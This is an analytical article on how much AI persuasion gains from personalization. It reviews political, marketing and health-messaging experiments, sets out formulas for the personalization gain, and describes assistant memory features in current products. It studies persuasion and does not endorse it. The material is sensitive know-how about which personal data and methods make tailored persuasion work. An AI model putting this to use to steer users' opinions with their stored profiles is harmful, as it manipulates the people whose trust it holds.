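# Will personalized AI persuasion gain more from memory, richer data and stronger models?

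## What a personalization gain is and how it could grow

Personalized persuasion means using what you know about someone to tailor an attempt to change their mind. Good salespeople do this as they talk with a customer, and political campaigns do it with voter records and call it microtargeting. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, make it cheap because one model can write a different appeal for each reader or hold a different conversation with each. Many people therefore expect an AI system that knows a lot about someone to persuade that person much better than a system that knows nothing about them.

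*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the best-known large test, found almost no advantage from personalization. It reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which models tried to shift people's opinions on political issues. Information about the person added 0.43 percentage points to the effect on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalizing added more than one point.

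The models had little personal information to use, though. In the first experiment, the personalized version received the participant's opinion score on the issue and a short written explanation of it. The later experiments added age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to the participant. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. An assistant that someone has used every day for a year could have much more information about them, but researchers have barely studied this case. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalization, and most of the existing work relied on one-off scenarios such as rating a single fixed message. The small gain could therefore reflect either a real limit on what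 personal data can do or the thin profiles and short conversations in these experiments.

### Measuring the gain

Suppose researchers ask people to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agree that their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. They randomly assign participants to five groups and later ask the question again. The figures in this example are invented.

| What the group did | Average agreement afterwards | Persuasive effect |
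|---|---|---|
| Had no persuasive conversation | 50 | (baseline) |
| Talked with a human persuader | 55 | 5 pp |
| Talked with an AI that had somebody else's profile | 57 | 7 pp |
| Talked with the same AI without any profile | 59 | 9 pp |
| Talked with the same AI, which had their own profile | 60 | 10 pp |

The persuasive effect is the average change that a message or conversation causes, compared with not receiving it. One unit on the scale is a percentage point (pp). The personalization gain is the effect of the tailored version minus the effect of an untailored version from the same persuader, which here is 10 minus 9, or 1 pp. Only the group that talked with the AI without a profile can serve as the untailored control in this table.

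Each of the other subtractions gives a bigger number. The personalized AI scores 10 points higher than no conversation, but nine of those points would have come without the profile. It scores five points higher than the human, but that gap combines the effect of the profile with every other difference between an AI and a person.

AI and human persuaders also differ in ways unrelated to personal data, and the effects can be large. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI won by 4.6 points. It also wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching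 fell to zero. Writing more text, faster, can apparently produce a lead of several points, so a personalized AI may beat a human without any help from the personal data. This helps reconcile two earlier findings that *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews: GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but other large studies found that microtargeting added little to a strong generic prompt.

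Some experiments compare a message that fits the reader with one written for a different kind of reader. This comparison can overstate the gain from personalization, because a message that fits badly can do worse than a generic one. In the donation appeals of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), such falsely personalized messages did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalized messages beat generic ones in only one. Comparing only the correct and false profiles would have suggested that personalization worked in both studies.

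The 0.43-point estimate does not have these problems. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues calculated it without the no-persuasion group, comparing personalized conversations directly with non-personalized ones within the same type of model and training.

### Arguments, framing and manner

"Tailoring" can mean at least three things. A system can choose which arguments to use. For the driving charge, it might talk about air quality to the parent of a child with asthma and about faster deliveries to a shop owner. It can also keep the argument and change the framing, meaning the setting, the examples and the values it appeals to. For someone who takes the bus to work, it might describe shorter journeys on that person's route. It can also keep both the argument and the framing but change its manner of speaking, for example by being blunt or warm, brief or technical.

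Choosing arguments, framing them and matching someone's manner depend on different information. Choosing arguments helps only if people differ in which arguments move them and the data show that difference. Age and party might be enough for a rough guess. Framing needs biographical details that a list of demographics does not contain. Matching someone's manner may need hardly any stored data, since a few messages show how they write. A null result with a demographic profile is therefore mainly evidence about the choice of arguments, and weaker evidence about framing.

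Choosing arguments to suit each person may also add less when an AI already makes many of them. In the debating experiments, the unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why persuasion tends to rise with the number of claims. One is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a given person is most receptive to. Their data cannot separate this explanation from the others. If it is right, an untailored AI already gets much of the benefit of choosing well, so a profile would add less.

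Early evidence on manner is not encouraging for a would-be persuader. *Sensed but Not Told* describes studies that varied emotional language and expressed personality in conversations about charitable giving. These changes affected participants' trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they decided to donate. However, the studies varied style in general, and a style fitted to each person might do better.

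### Why the untailored control is partly tailored

Unlike a leaflet, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot can adapt to what a person says during a conversation, even without a profile of them. If a participant types that she drives her mother to hospital every week, the chatbot can reply with the exemptions for patients and carers. *It's (Getting) Personal*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), explains that the software adds earlier messages, or summaries of them, to each new prompt so that the model can use them for the rest of the session.

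The personalized model in the political experiments started with the participant's written reasons for holding an opinion. The control model did not, but participants could give the same reasons in their first message, and some surely did. The researchers also assigned one of eight persuasion strategies at random, and one of these, deep canvassing, required the model to draw out the person's views before arguing. The small gain of 0.43 points is therefore what a profile adds to a nine-minute conversation, which is a harder test than adding it to a leaflet.

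Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversation was more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. Adaptation within the conversation cannot explain all of that difference, because a conversation also has room for many more facts. And the deep canvassing prompt did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Still, the control condition may already include some of what people worry about in personalized AI. Stored data can add much only if it contains something useful that the person would not have mentioned anyway.

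### How personal information reaches a model

A language model produces each reply from its training and the text it is given, called its context. The simplest way to personalize a reply is to put a profile of the person into the context, along with an instruction to use it. The first of the political experiments worked this way.

Assistant memory is a variation on the same technique. Willison, in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, examined the hidden instructions behind the first version of OpenAI's memory feature. They gave the model a tool called "bio", which it could use to save notes on anything worth keeping, and these notes then appeared in the context of later conversations. Mechanically, a memory is a profile that the system writes itself. It differs from other profiles in how much it holds and where the contents come from.

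When a record is too long to include in full, the software has to select from it. Sampson and Bogen describe retrieval, in which a search finds stored passages close in meaning to the current message and adds only those, and user modelling, in which a separate model compresses someone's behaviour into a summary or a string of numbers. Both were designed for helpfulness, which may make them less effective for persuasion. A search for passages about road charges could easily miss a note about the person's sick mother, even though that note might have moved them most.

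A personalization gain could also come from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. In the second political experiment, about half of the example conversations included the participant's details, so the model could have learned how successful persuasion varies with the kind of person. Sampson and Bogen consider it conceivable to train a model on one individual's history instead, but say that developers mostly fine-tune for groups of users or for specialist fields.

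Finally, a system can write several replies and pick one. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model, a reward model, to predict how much a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn the main model produced at least 12 candidates, and the reward model chose among them, sometimes using the participant's personal data. If all the candidates make the same generic case, even detailed personal data can't make the chosen reply personal. Reply selection, with or without personal data, helped the big commercial models less than the open ones. The researchers suspected that this was because commercial models may give more uniform replies.

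### Memory in current products

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). On 10 April 2025 it extended the feature from saved notes to all of a user's past conversations, at first for paying subscribers. On 3 June 2025 it began giving free users a lighter version that covered recent conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 design, in which a background process draws on many conversations to keep a summary of the user up to date. For example, it changes a note that someone is going to Singapore in July to say that they went, once the trip has passed.

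Users can now move such records to Gemini. On 26 March 2026, Sanglaji (2026) announced in *Make the switch* that they could import memories from other assistants and upload their full chat history as a file. Gemini can also draw on Gmail, Photos and Search history if the user grants access. This data is much richer than anything used in the political experiments, and it includes material that people didn't write for a chatbot. Anthropic opened Claude's memory to free users in the same month (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, this memory focuses on work and may not keep imported personal details unrelated to it, so a long record doesn't always contain intimate information.

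The companies judge these features by usefulness. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls relevant facts, follows stated preferences and notices that time has passed. A model that scored better on these tests would be a better-informed persuader, but the tests don't measure whether it would persuade better.

### Three routes to a larger gain, and a rival explanation

Longer memory could raise the gain because months of conversation can reveal things that no questionnaire covers, such as which arguments a person has already rejected and which ones made them hesitate. Richer data could raise it by replacing what people say about themselves with records of what they do, including purchases, searches and messages to friends. Stronger models could raise it without new data if they infer better from the same record what will persuade someone.

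A stronger model also argues better without a profile, so it can be more persuasive without gaining more from personalization. If next year's model moves people by 14 points untailored and 15 points tailored, its persuasive effect has grown by half since the invented example above, but its personalization gain is still one point. AI persuasion may therefore become as powerful as some people fear without personalization being the reason. The gain grows only if capability helps the tailored version more than the untailored one.

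Long use could also make a system more persuasive by building trust, even if its tailoring doesn't improve. In the debating experiments, persuaders and participants were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that relationships can make messages unusually effective. An assistant that has given someone good advice for a year might persuade that person with an argument it would use on anybody.

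Memory makes the two explanations hard to separate because being remembered may itself build trust, and companies appeal to this in their marketing. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, traces how they went from promising in early 2024 that users would not have to repeat information to Microsoft's claim in April 2025 that Copilot remembers "not just what you said, but who you are". If users believe this, switching off memory removes both the data and some of the familiarity, so researchers could not tell which loss caused the resulting drop in persuasion.

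## What theory predicts about more data and better models

A persuader with several possible messages has to choose one for each person. Without personal data, the best policy is to send everyone the message with the highest average effect. With data, the persuader can predict how well each message would work on a given person and send the one predicted to work best. The personalization gain is the difference between the average results of the two policies. Some experiments follow this definition closely, such as a political advertising study described by MIT Sloan. Researchers compared the ad that had done best in earlier testing with ads that a machine learning model picked for each participant using one to four personal characteristics.

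For a persuader that uses information perfectly, the gain can't be negative. Suppose a city has two arguments for its driving charge, clean air and shorter journeys, and the clean-air argument works better on average. A persuader that learns someone's age can still use the clean-air argument. It switches only when age makes the other argument the better bet, and switching only in those cases can't lower the average. In symbols, if Yₖ is the effect of message k and x is the data about the person, then

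E[maxₖ E(Yₖ | x)] ≥ maxₖ E(Yₖ).

The left side is the average result when each person gets the best message for their data, and the right side is the average result when everyone gets the single best message.

Response heterogeneity, or how much people differ in which message persuades them most, limits the gain from personalization. If the clean-air argument works best on every resident, knowing everything about them would not help choose a better one. This is true even if some residents are far easier to persuade than others.

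*When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) illustrates this with a shop that sends each customer one of two texts, such as "sale ends today" or a warning that few items are left. In one version, the texts bring in an average of 24.5 and 26.5 per customer, and choosing between them by income raises the average to 26.9. In the other, income affects the response to each text just as strongly, but the averages are 19.5 and 31.5. The second text works better at every income level, so choosing by income adds nothing.

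### A worked case

Suppose a persuader has K messages with the same average effect, but each person responds better or worse than average to each one. A person's deviations from the average are independent across messages and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The persuader's predictions of these deviations have a correlation of r with the true values, where r is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

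On a standard scale, the K predictions for a person are K random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The persuader picks the highest. With ten messages, the highest draw averages about 1.54. The chosen message will usually disappoint, though, because a message with a prediction one standard deviation above average turns out, on average, only r standard deviations above it. An untailored persuader gets just the average effect, since all the messages are equally good on average. The gain is therefore

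gain = r × s × (expected maximum of K standard normal draws).

With illustrative values of s = 2 pp and K = 10, the gain is 0.62 pp at r = 0.2, 1.85 pp at r = 0.6 and 3.08 pp with perfect prediction (r = 1).

The formula also shows why a small gain is hard to interpret. The 0.43 pp gain in the large political experiments is consistent with r = 0.14, s = 2 pp and ten messages, in which case perfect prediction would multiply it by seven. But it is equally consistent with r = 0.4 and s = 0.7 pp, and then no amount of data could raise it above about 1.1 pp. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from one experiment with one kind of profile. They would have to measure how much people's responses differ, or vary the data and see whether the gain changes.

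Real messages violate the assumptions in ways that mostly lower the gain. Someone who responds well to one message often responds well to the others. If responses to different messages have correlation ρ, the formula needs an extra factor of √(1 − ρ), because general openness to persuasion doesn't help choose between messages. At ρ = 0.8, the ceiling in the example falls from 3.08 to 1.38 pp.

Personalization gains less when one message is better on average, especially when prediction is weak. Shchetkina and Berman derive a formula for the gain with two messages and perfect prediction. With s = 2 pp and independent responses, it gives 1.13 pp if both messages are equally good on average, 0.40 pp if one is better by 2 pp, and 0.10 pp if it is better by 4 pp. Imperfect prediction shrinks the gain further. With the averages 2 pp apart, the gain is only 0.10 pp at r = 0.6 and practically zero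 at r = 0.2, because the data almost never justify choosing the message that is worse on average. On such a topic, a thin profile could produce a null result even though a very good one would produce a small gain.

### What longer memory, richer data and stronger models would change

The correlation r depends on what the persuader knows. A simple way to represent this is to assume that each observation of a person, such as one answer or one remark in a chat, is a noisy measurement of some trait. Then

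r = v × √(nq / (1 + (n − 1)q)).

Here n is the number of observations, and q is the reliability of one observation, meaning the share of its variation that reflects the trait rather than noise. The last term, v, is how strongly the trait affects the person's response to the messages. The expression under the square root is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to calculate how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions.

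If a single observation is poor (q = 0.1), r rises from 0.32v after one observation to 0.73v after ten and 0.96v after a hundred. The gains below assume s = 2 pp and ten messages.

| Observations | Weak trait (v = 0.2) | Stronger trait (v = 0.6) | Trait that fully governs response (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 pp | 0.58 pp | 0.97 pp |
| 10 | 0.45 pp | 1.34 pp | 2.23 pp |
| 100 | 0.59 pp | 1.77 pp | 2.95 pp |
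| No limit | 0.62 pp | 1.85 pp | 3.08 pp |

Longer memory mainly raises n, and the gains soon become small. Going from ten observations to a hundred adds at most about 0.7 pp, and all further observations together add at most 0.13 pp. Richer data can raise v, which matters more. One observation of the stronger trait helps about as much as a hundred of the weak one.

For many of the traits in existing experiments, more observations would hardly help. A single question is enough to learn someone's age, and a short questionnaire can measure personality well. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) used 30 statements to measure five personality traits, with reliabilities between 0.78 and 0.87. Those reliabilities put r between 0.88v and 0.93v, so a year of chat logs could measure extraversion only slightly better. If tailoring to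 age, party or a good personality score adds little, poor measurement of those traits is unlikely to be the main reason.

Memory can also add new kinds of measurements. For example, an assistant might record that someone has already heard and dismissed the argument about clean air. This is much closer to a direct observation of how the person responds to messages, so it would raise v as well as n. But many notes in a long record concern the same few topics, and some are out of date, so a thousand notes could provide far less information than a thousand independent observations.

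Shchetkina and Berman give a real example of richer data in two trials of text messages encouraging flu shots. One trial covered 689,693 people at Walmart and recorded 12 background variables. The other covered only 74,811 patients of two health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger, but recorded 22 variables, including previous flu shots. Compared with sending everyone the best single message, the best method of choosing a message for each person raised vaccinations by 4% in the Walmart trial and 18% in the Penn-Geisinger trial. When they used only the variables recorded in both trials, their estimate of how much outcomes varied with the data fell by two-thirds in the Penn-Geisinger trial, to nearly the Walmart level. The extra variables seem to explain most of the difference between the trials.

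The 18% is a relative increase in flu vaccination, not a forecast for political persuasion. The share of patients vaccinated rose from 31.5% to 37.3%, with standard errors of 1.4 and 1.8 points, under the best of five methods. Vaccination history also predicts whether someone will get a flu shot whichever text message they receive, so some of the estimated variation is unrelated to the choice of message.

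The same trials show how much the method of analysis can matter. In the Penn-Geisinger data, a simple linear regression gained 3%, compared with 18% for the best method. In the thinner Walmart data, the corresponding figures were 1% and 4%. The estimates are noisy, but they fit the idea that better inference helps more when the data are richer. Stronger AI models could raise the personalization gain by getting closer to the highest r that the data allow.

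A stronger model could also raise K by writing more kinds of message. Jacob Teeny, a marketing professor who studies personalized messages, told Bhargava in *Personalized persuasion and the role of AI* that advertisers used to write for perhaps five types of customer, whereas AI can write a separate message for each person. In the formula, the gain rises slowly as messages are added. The expected maximum is 1.16 for five messages, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. With s = 2 pp, going from five messages to a thousand would raise the gain from 2.33 to 6.48 pp with perfect prediction, and from 0.47 to 1.30 pp at r = 0.2.

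Even this assumes that people's responses to a thousand messages are independent of one another. A thousand rewordings of the clean-air argument would count as only a few messages. Adding messages can even reduce the gain from personalization. Shchetkina and Berman simulated a case in which most messages have the same average effect but a few stand out. As they added messages, the gain rose and then fell, because a larger set was more likely to include one that did very well with everyone. Similarly, an AI model that finds an excellent generic argument could become more persuasive but gain less from personalization.

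### Would psychological traits work better than demographics?

Teeny and Sandra Matz, who studies psychological targeting at Columbia Business School, argue that experiments with disappointing results have often used the wrong data. Their 2024 letter discusses a study by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, in which tailoring political messages to ten demographic attributes did not make them more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarizes the letter's reasoning that tailoring to demographics shouldn't help if people don't consider them psychologically important. Teeny and Matz recommend using richer characteristics, such as personality or moral foundations, which are the principles, like fairness or loyalty, that someone uses to judge right and wrong. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) gives Teeny's example of an advertiser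 who shows a science fiction fan a commercial for a fantasy film, unaware that this fan dislikes dragons and elves.

This is a claim about v in the formula. If v is 0.2 for demographics and 0.6 for psychological traits, switching from demographics to traits triples the gain, however long the record is. The reasoning is plausible, but those values of v are assumptions, and the evidence for a large difference is weaker than it may look.

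Matz and colleagues had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone ads, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts, and asked people which ad in each pair was more effective. In their larger test of these ads, with 471 participants, personality predicted the preference with standardized coefficients of 0.29 for extraversion, 0.20 for conscientiousness and 0.16 for openness. Agreeableness did not predict it. If 0.29 is a rough stand-in for r, this matching effect would produce a small gain of 0.33 pp with two messages and s = 2 pp. The estimate is inexact because noisy ratings lower the coefficient, and because people's judgments of an ad may not match how much it changes their minds.

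This design also can't separate the benefit of a matching ad from the harm of a mismatched one, a problem that *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* finds common in studies of matched messages. A trait can also matter to people and still be useless for tailoring. For example, Matz and colleagues wrote no ads for neuroticism because messages for emotionally stable people would appeal to anxious people too, which leaves no reason to send the two groups different messages.

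In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) called it puzzling to expect a null result from demographics, citing decades of research showing that party, race, age and gender shape political attitudes, voting and receptivity to messages. Only receptivity bears directly on v. A persuader who knows someone's party may know exactly where they stand on a tax and still know little about which argument would move them. Similarly, personality predicts many preferences but does not necessarily predict how people respond to different arguments.

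They also reply that campaigns have demographic data but rarely have personality scores. They agree with Teeny and Matz that the language model hardly personalized its messages, and had already suggested that their results might be a lower bound. Their study therefore can't distinguish a low v from poor use of the data. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a 2024 review, finds that personalization effects have tended to appear in studies with psychological data but not in those with demographic data. It considers it premature to attribute this difference to the type of data, because the studies differ in many other ways.

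*Strengthening personalized matching by targeting persuasive messages to strong traits* (Briñol, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that a trait predicts someone's judgments and behaviour better when the person is confident of having it. If so, v differs from person to person even for the same trait. Two people may get the same extraversion score even though only one thinks of herself as outgoing. An assistant's long record of a user could help a persuader find out which traits matter to that person, perhaps better than a questionnaire would, although nothing guarantees this.

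### Why the gain could be flat or negative

People may respond too similarly for personalization to add much. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute the assumption behind microtargeting, that different groups respond differently to the same message. If s were only 0.3 pp, perfect prediction among ten messages would add just 0.46 pp, and memory and better models could do little to raise that limit.

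A chatbot may also learn what the profile contains from the conversation. Suppose a chatbot without stored data picks up ten useful observations while it talks. With v = 0.6 and q = 0.1, it already gains 1.34 pp from tailoring its replies. Adding a memory with a hundred more observations raises this to 1.78 pp, so the memory adds only 0.44 pp. Comparing the chatbot with memory to a leaflet would show the full 1.78 pp. Kellogg Insight mentions that a chatbot could prompt people to reveal useful information, and the better models become at this, the less stored data will add.

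The gain can be negative only if the persuader uses its data imperfectly, for example by trusting data that is useless. Suppose one of two messages is better by 2 pp on average, and the persuader assigns them according to an irrelevant trait, half to each. It loses 1 pp compared with sending everyone the better message. Wrong data can be worse than useless data. Two experiments in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* show that a message mismatched to someone's motivations can reduce persuasion.

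Language models may be especially prone to this mistake, since an instruction to use a profile doesn't indicate whether using it will help. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 407 people considered a fictional city's flood-protection budget and then talked with an assistant that argued against the experts' advice. All versions of the assistant used the same prepared arguments, but the tailored ones mentioned the participant's work, studies or hobbies and explained the arguments with analogies from them. A neutral version without tailoring was the most persuasive. A person's hobby gives them no reason to doubt flood experts, and the analogies may only have distracted from the arguments.

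People can also resent being profiled. *Recognition and Resistance as Dual Pathways in Self-Relevant Advertising* explains that when an ad reveals knowledge about consumers, they may feel recognized or intruded upon, depending on trust and on how much control they feel they have over their information. *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) also describes cases where matched messages backfired. If resentment reduces the effect by 1 pp, the 0.62 pp gain from weak prediction becomes a 0.38 pp loss.

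If people react only to visible tailoring, a persuader that foresees the resentment can avoid it by using the generic message. But people may also react to the system keeping a record of them. The proof that the gain can't be negative assumes that having data doesn't itself change how people respond, and an assistant with a well-known memory feature may violate that assumption. Any trust that comes from being remembered could instead increase persuasion, even when r is zero.

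## Earlier experiments with prepared messages

The maximum gain from personalization depends mostly on how much people differ in which messages persuade them and how well personal data predict those differences. Researchers were measuring both long before chatbots existed, using ads, leaflets and letters written in advance. These experiments provide some evidence about the people an AI system would be trying to persuade, but not about how well the system uses a profile.

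### Targeting on one characteristic or several

The political advertising study mentioned in the previous section, *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023), came closest to measuring the gain as theory defines it. In 2022, the researchers showed more than 23,000 people in an online survey video ads about either a US immigration bill or universal basic income. A control group received only basic information about the policy. In a review of the field, *Persuasive Political Targeting*, Druckman (2023) counts 26 messages, which used appeals to values, expert opinion and other techniques. The researchers then trained a machine learning model on the responses to identify which ad worked best on which kind of person.

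The second phase tested the model's choices on more than 5,000 new people. Some saw an ad picked at random, some saw the ad that had done best overall, and some saw the ad the model chose for them. The model based its choices on one to four characteristics, such as party, age and moral values. Its choices moved opinion about 70% more than the best single ad and 200% more than a random one.

Targeting on one characteristic, such as party, was enough to get the whole advantage, and targeting on several worked no better. In MIT News' *Study*, David Rand, one of the researchers, says they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", referring to the use of several characteristics rather than to targeting in general.

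The advantage also depended on the topic. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Political micro targeting peril or fizzer*, the targeted ads on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad. The advantage on basic income must therefore have been much smaller. In another experiment, the researchers targeted people with ads about different issues, using characteristics such as political knowledge, race and education. This did no better than showing everyone the best single ad.

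Adding more characteristics didn't help, perhaps because age and moral values reveal little about someone's response once the persuader knows their party. The model may also have had too few responses to learn from. Dividing 23,000 people among 26 ads leaves about 900 per ad. Splitting those by party gives groups of about 450, and splitting them by four yes-or-no characteristics gives 16 groups of about 56. Assuming opinions have a standard deviation of 28 points, the standard error of a group's average is 1.3 pp for the party groups and 3.7 pp for the smaller groups. A machine learning model does better than this because it shares information between groups, but differences of one or two points would still be hard to detect.

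Real campaigns have the same problem. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. The campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people, or roughly 800 people per ad. That helps a campaign find its better ads, but it is little data for learning which people respond to which ads.

A study of light bulbs seems to point the other way. In *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, Sheldon, DeShazo and Friscia (2023) gave each of 1,802 US adults one of three reasons to buy efficient bulbs: saving money, protecting the climate or depending less on foreign energy. Participants then made six choices between two bulbs, the last with real money. The researchers trained a separate model for each message on the roughly 600 people who had seen it, then used the three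 models to predict which message would lead each person to the most efficient choice. The table shows the predicted average rating of the chosen bulbs, from 1 for excellent efficiency to 4 for poor.

| Personal variables used | Best single message | Message chosen for each person | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 1.88 | 1.84 | 0.04 |
| 63 | 1.88 | 1.79 | 0.09 |

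The predicted gain is nine times as large with 63 variables as with 10. But Sheldon and colleagues never sent the chosen messages to new people, so the gain is only a prediction. Picking the best of several noisy predictions also overstates the gain. Suppose all three messages work equally well on everyone, but each prediction has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Picking the best of the three would then show a gain of about 0.085 where none exists. More variables create more ways for such errors to arise, so some or all of the apparent growth could be noise. They tested the model on respondents it had not been trained on, and it predicted their average choice to within 0.1%, but a model can get the average right and still pick the wrong message for each individual.

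Tappin and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they tested their targeting on new people. The flu-shot trials in the previous section are the best counterexample. Their richer data included records of previous flu shots, the behaviour the messages were meant to change.

*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) tested five ads attacking Joe Biden during the 2020 election and found that targeted ads beat randomly assigned ones by 7 to 9 pp. That is much larger than the gains from AI personalization, but the experiment did not compare targeting with showing everyone the best single ad. In Tappin and colleagues' figures, showing everyone the best ad accounts for nearly two-fifths of targeting's advantage over a random ad.

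A later British experiment illustrates how persuasive a good generic message can be. Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, asked people to choose between climate messages that differed in, for example, whether they featured tax incentives or bans and whether they opened positively or negatively. The researchers used the answers to build one broadly popular message and to train a model that assembled a different message for each person. In a second sample, the popular message raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52% and comfortably beat the individual messages, which did better only among people who already favoured climate action.

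However, the model had learned which messages people preferred, and those may not be the messages that change their minds. Messages it predicted someone would dislike also reduced support by more than messages it predicted they would like increased it.

### Do different groups respond differently?

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) argues that persuasive information moves people from different groups in the same direction and by about the same amount, and he has collected much of the evidence for this. For example, an argument for immigration slightly raises support among both opponents and supporters of immigration, so the two sides remain about as far apart as before.

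In one of the larger tests, described by Druckman, Coppock and colleagues examined 27 survey experiments and found that the effect of the messages did not differ by age, education, gender, ideology, party or race. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found a similar result for real campaign ads in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*. During the 2016 presidential election, they repeated an experiment week after week, testing 49 ads on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The effects were small regardless of who paid for the ad, the type of ad or the viewer's party.

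These results count against targeting by demographics. They are weaker evidence about how much individuals differ in their responses, because two people of the same age, party and education may still respond to quite different arguments, and comparing group averages can't reveal this. Druckman adds that the experiments used general messages not written for a particular audience, so their similar effects don't show that matched messages would fail.

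Small group differences are compatible with the 70% advantage from targeting by a single characteristic. Suppose one ad moves Democrats by 4 pp and Republicans by 2 pp, and another does the reverse. In an evenly split population, each ad moves people by 3 pp on average, but sending each party its better ad moves them by 4 pp, a third more. Persuasion still looks roughly parallel because all the effects are positive and small.

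An ordinary experiment would probably miss a 2 pp difference between the parties' responses. If the standard deviation is again 28 points, and the ad and control groups each include 500 people from each party, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 pp. Reducing it to 0.7 pp, to detect a 2 pp difference clearly, would require about 25,600 people for one ad. Coppock's evidence therefore rules out large differences between demographic groups, but it is less informative about differences of a point or two, which could still be a large share of a small effect.

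Groups respond more differently when a message signals whose side it is on. Druckman cites an experiment by Flores and Coppock in which Spanish-language ads raised support for candidates among bilingual voters and lowered it among people who spoke only English, compared with identical ads in English. Endorsements from a person's own party have moved opinions by 3% to 43% of the scale, depending on the study. Coppock treats such group cues as separate from persuasive information, so these results don't contradict the parallel pattern. But they suggest that a persuader could gain more by using a profile to signal a shared identity than by using it to pick arguments, and could also lose more by guessing wrong.

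### Tailored health messages

Health researchers have tested personalization for longer than researchers in politics or AI. In a typical study, people fill in a questionnaire about smoking, diet or exercise, and a computer assembles a letter from prepared paragraphs that suit their answers. Many of these programs tailor their messages to the person's "stage of change", meaning whether they are not yet thinking about changing, preparing to change or keeping up a new habit.

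In 2007, Noar and colleagues combined 57 studies of printed materials like these. The average correlation between receiving tailored material and changing behaviour was 0.074, equivalent to a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. *A Scoping Review of Tailored Self-management Interventions among Adults* describes this as a slight advantage and notes that it varied with the amount of contact, how researchers tailored the material, the population and what the comparison group received.

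The measured effect of tailored messages depends heavily on the comparison group. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* covers 12 studies of exercise messages tailored to the recipient's stage of change. Tailored messages significantly increased exercise in all six studies that compared them with no message or a message about something else. Only the other six studies, which compared them with a generic exercise message, estimate the gain from personalization. Tailored messages significantly increased exercise in only one of these, although three more leaned the same way or found a benefit for a subgroup.

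Later summaries often pool comparisons of tailored materials against generic ones with comparisons against no materials. A review of smoking programs cited in *How lay health workers tailor in effective health behaviour change interventions* did this and found a ratio of 1.28 in favor of tailored materials, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.37. Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi (2010) combined 88 studies of computer-tailored programs, with 106,243 participants in total. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* reports that 56% of women in the tailored programs kept up regular mammograms, compared with 50% in the comparison groups. Whether the advice came in print, on a computer or through an automated phone call made no significant difference.

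A gain of six percentage points is worthwhile for a screening program, but tailoring doesn't reliably help. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* found that it added nothing in 6 of 23 studies, including one in which people given tailored programs and people given untailored ones were equally active over 13 months.

Health studies provide little evidence on whether tailoring messages to more variables helps. *Efficacy of tailored-print interventions to promote physical activity* refers to the "black box of tailoring", because researchers still did not know which parts of it made messages effective. It is also unclear whether the choice of psychological theory, which determines what the questionnaire asks, makes a difference. *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* compared studies that used social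 cognitive theory, the most common choice, with studies that didn't. Those using the theory had larger effects in one group of studies and smaller effects in another, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Some evidence suggests that tailoring gains from repeated contact. *Characterizing Periodic Messaging Interventions Across Health Behaviors and Media* describes a trial by Heimendinger and colleagues that encouraged people to eat more fruit and vegetables. Tailored materials had an advantage when participants received four mailings, but not when they received only one. People were also more likely to read and remember the tailored versions. In another trial in the same review, people who got tailored letters read more of them than people who got generic ones.

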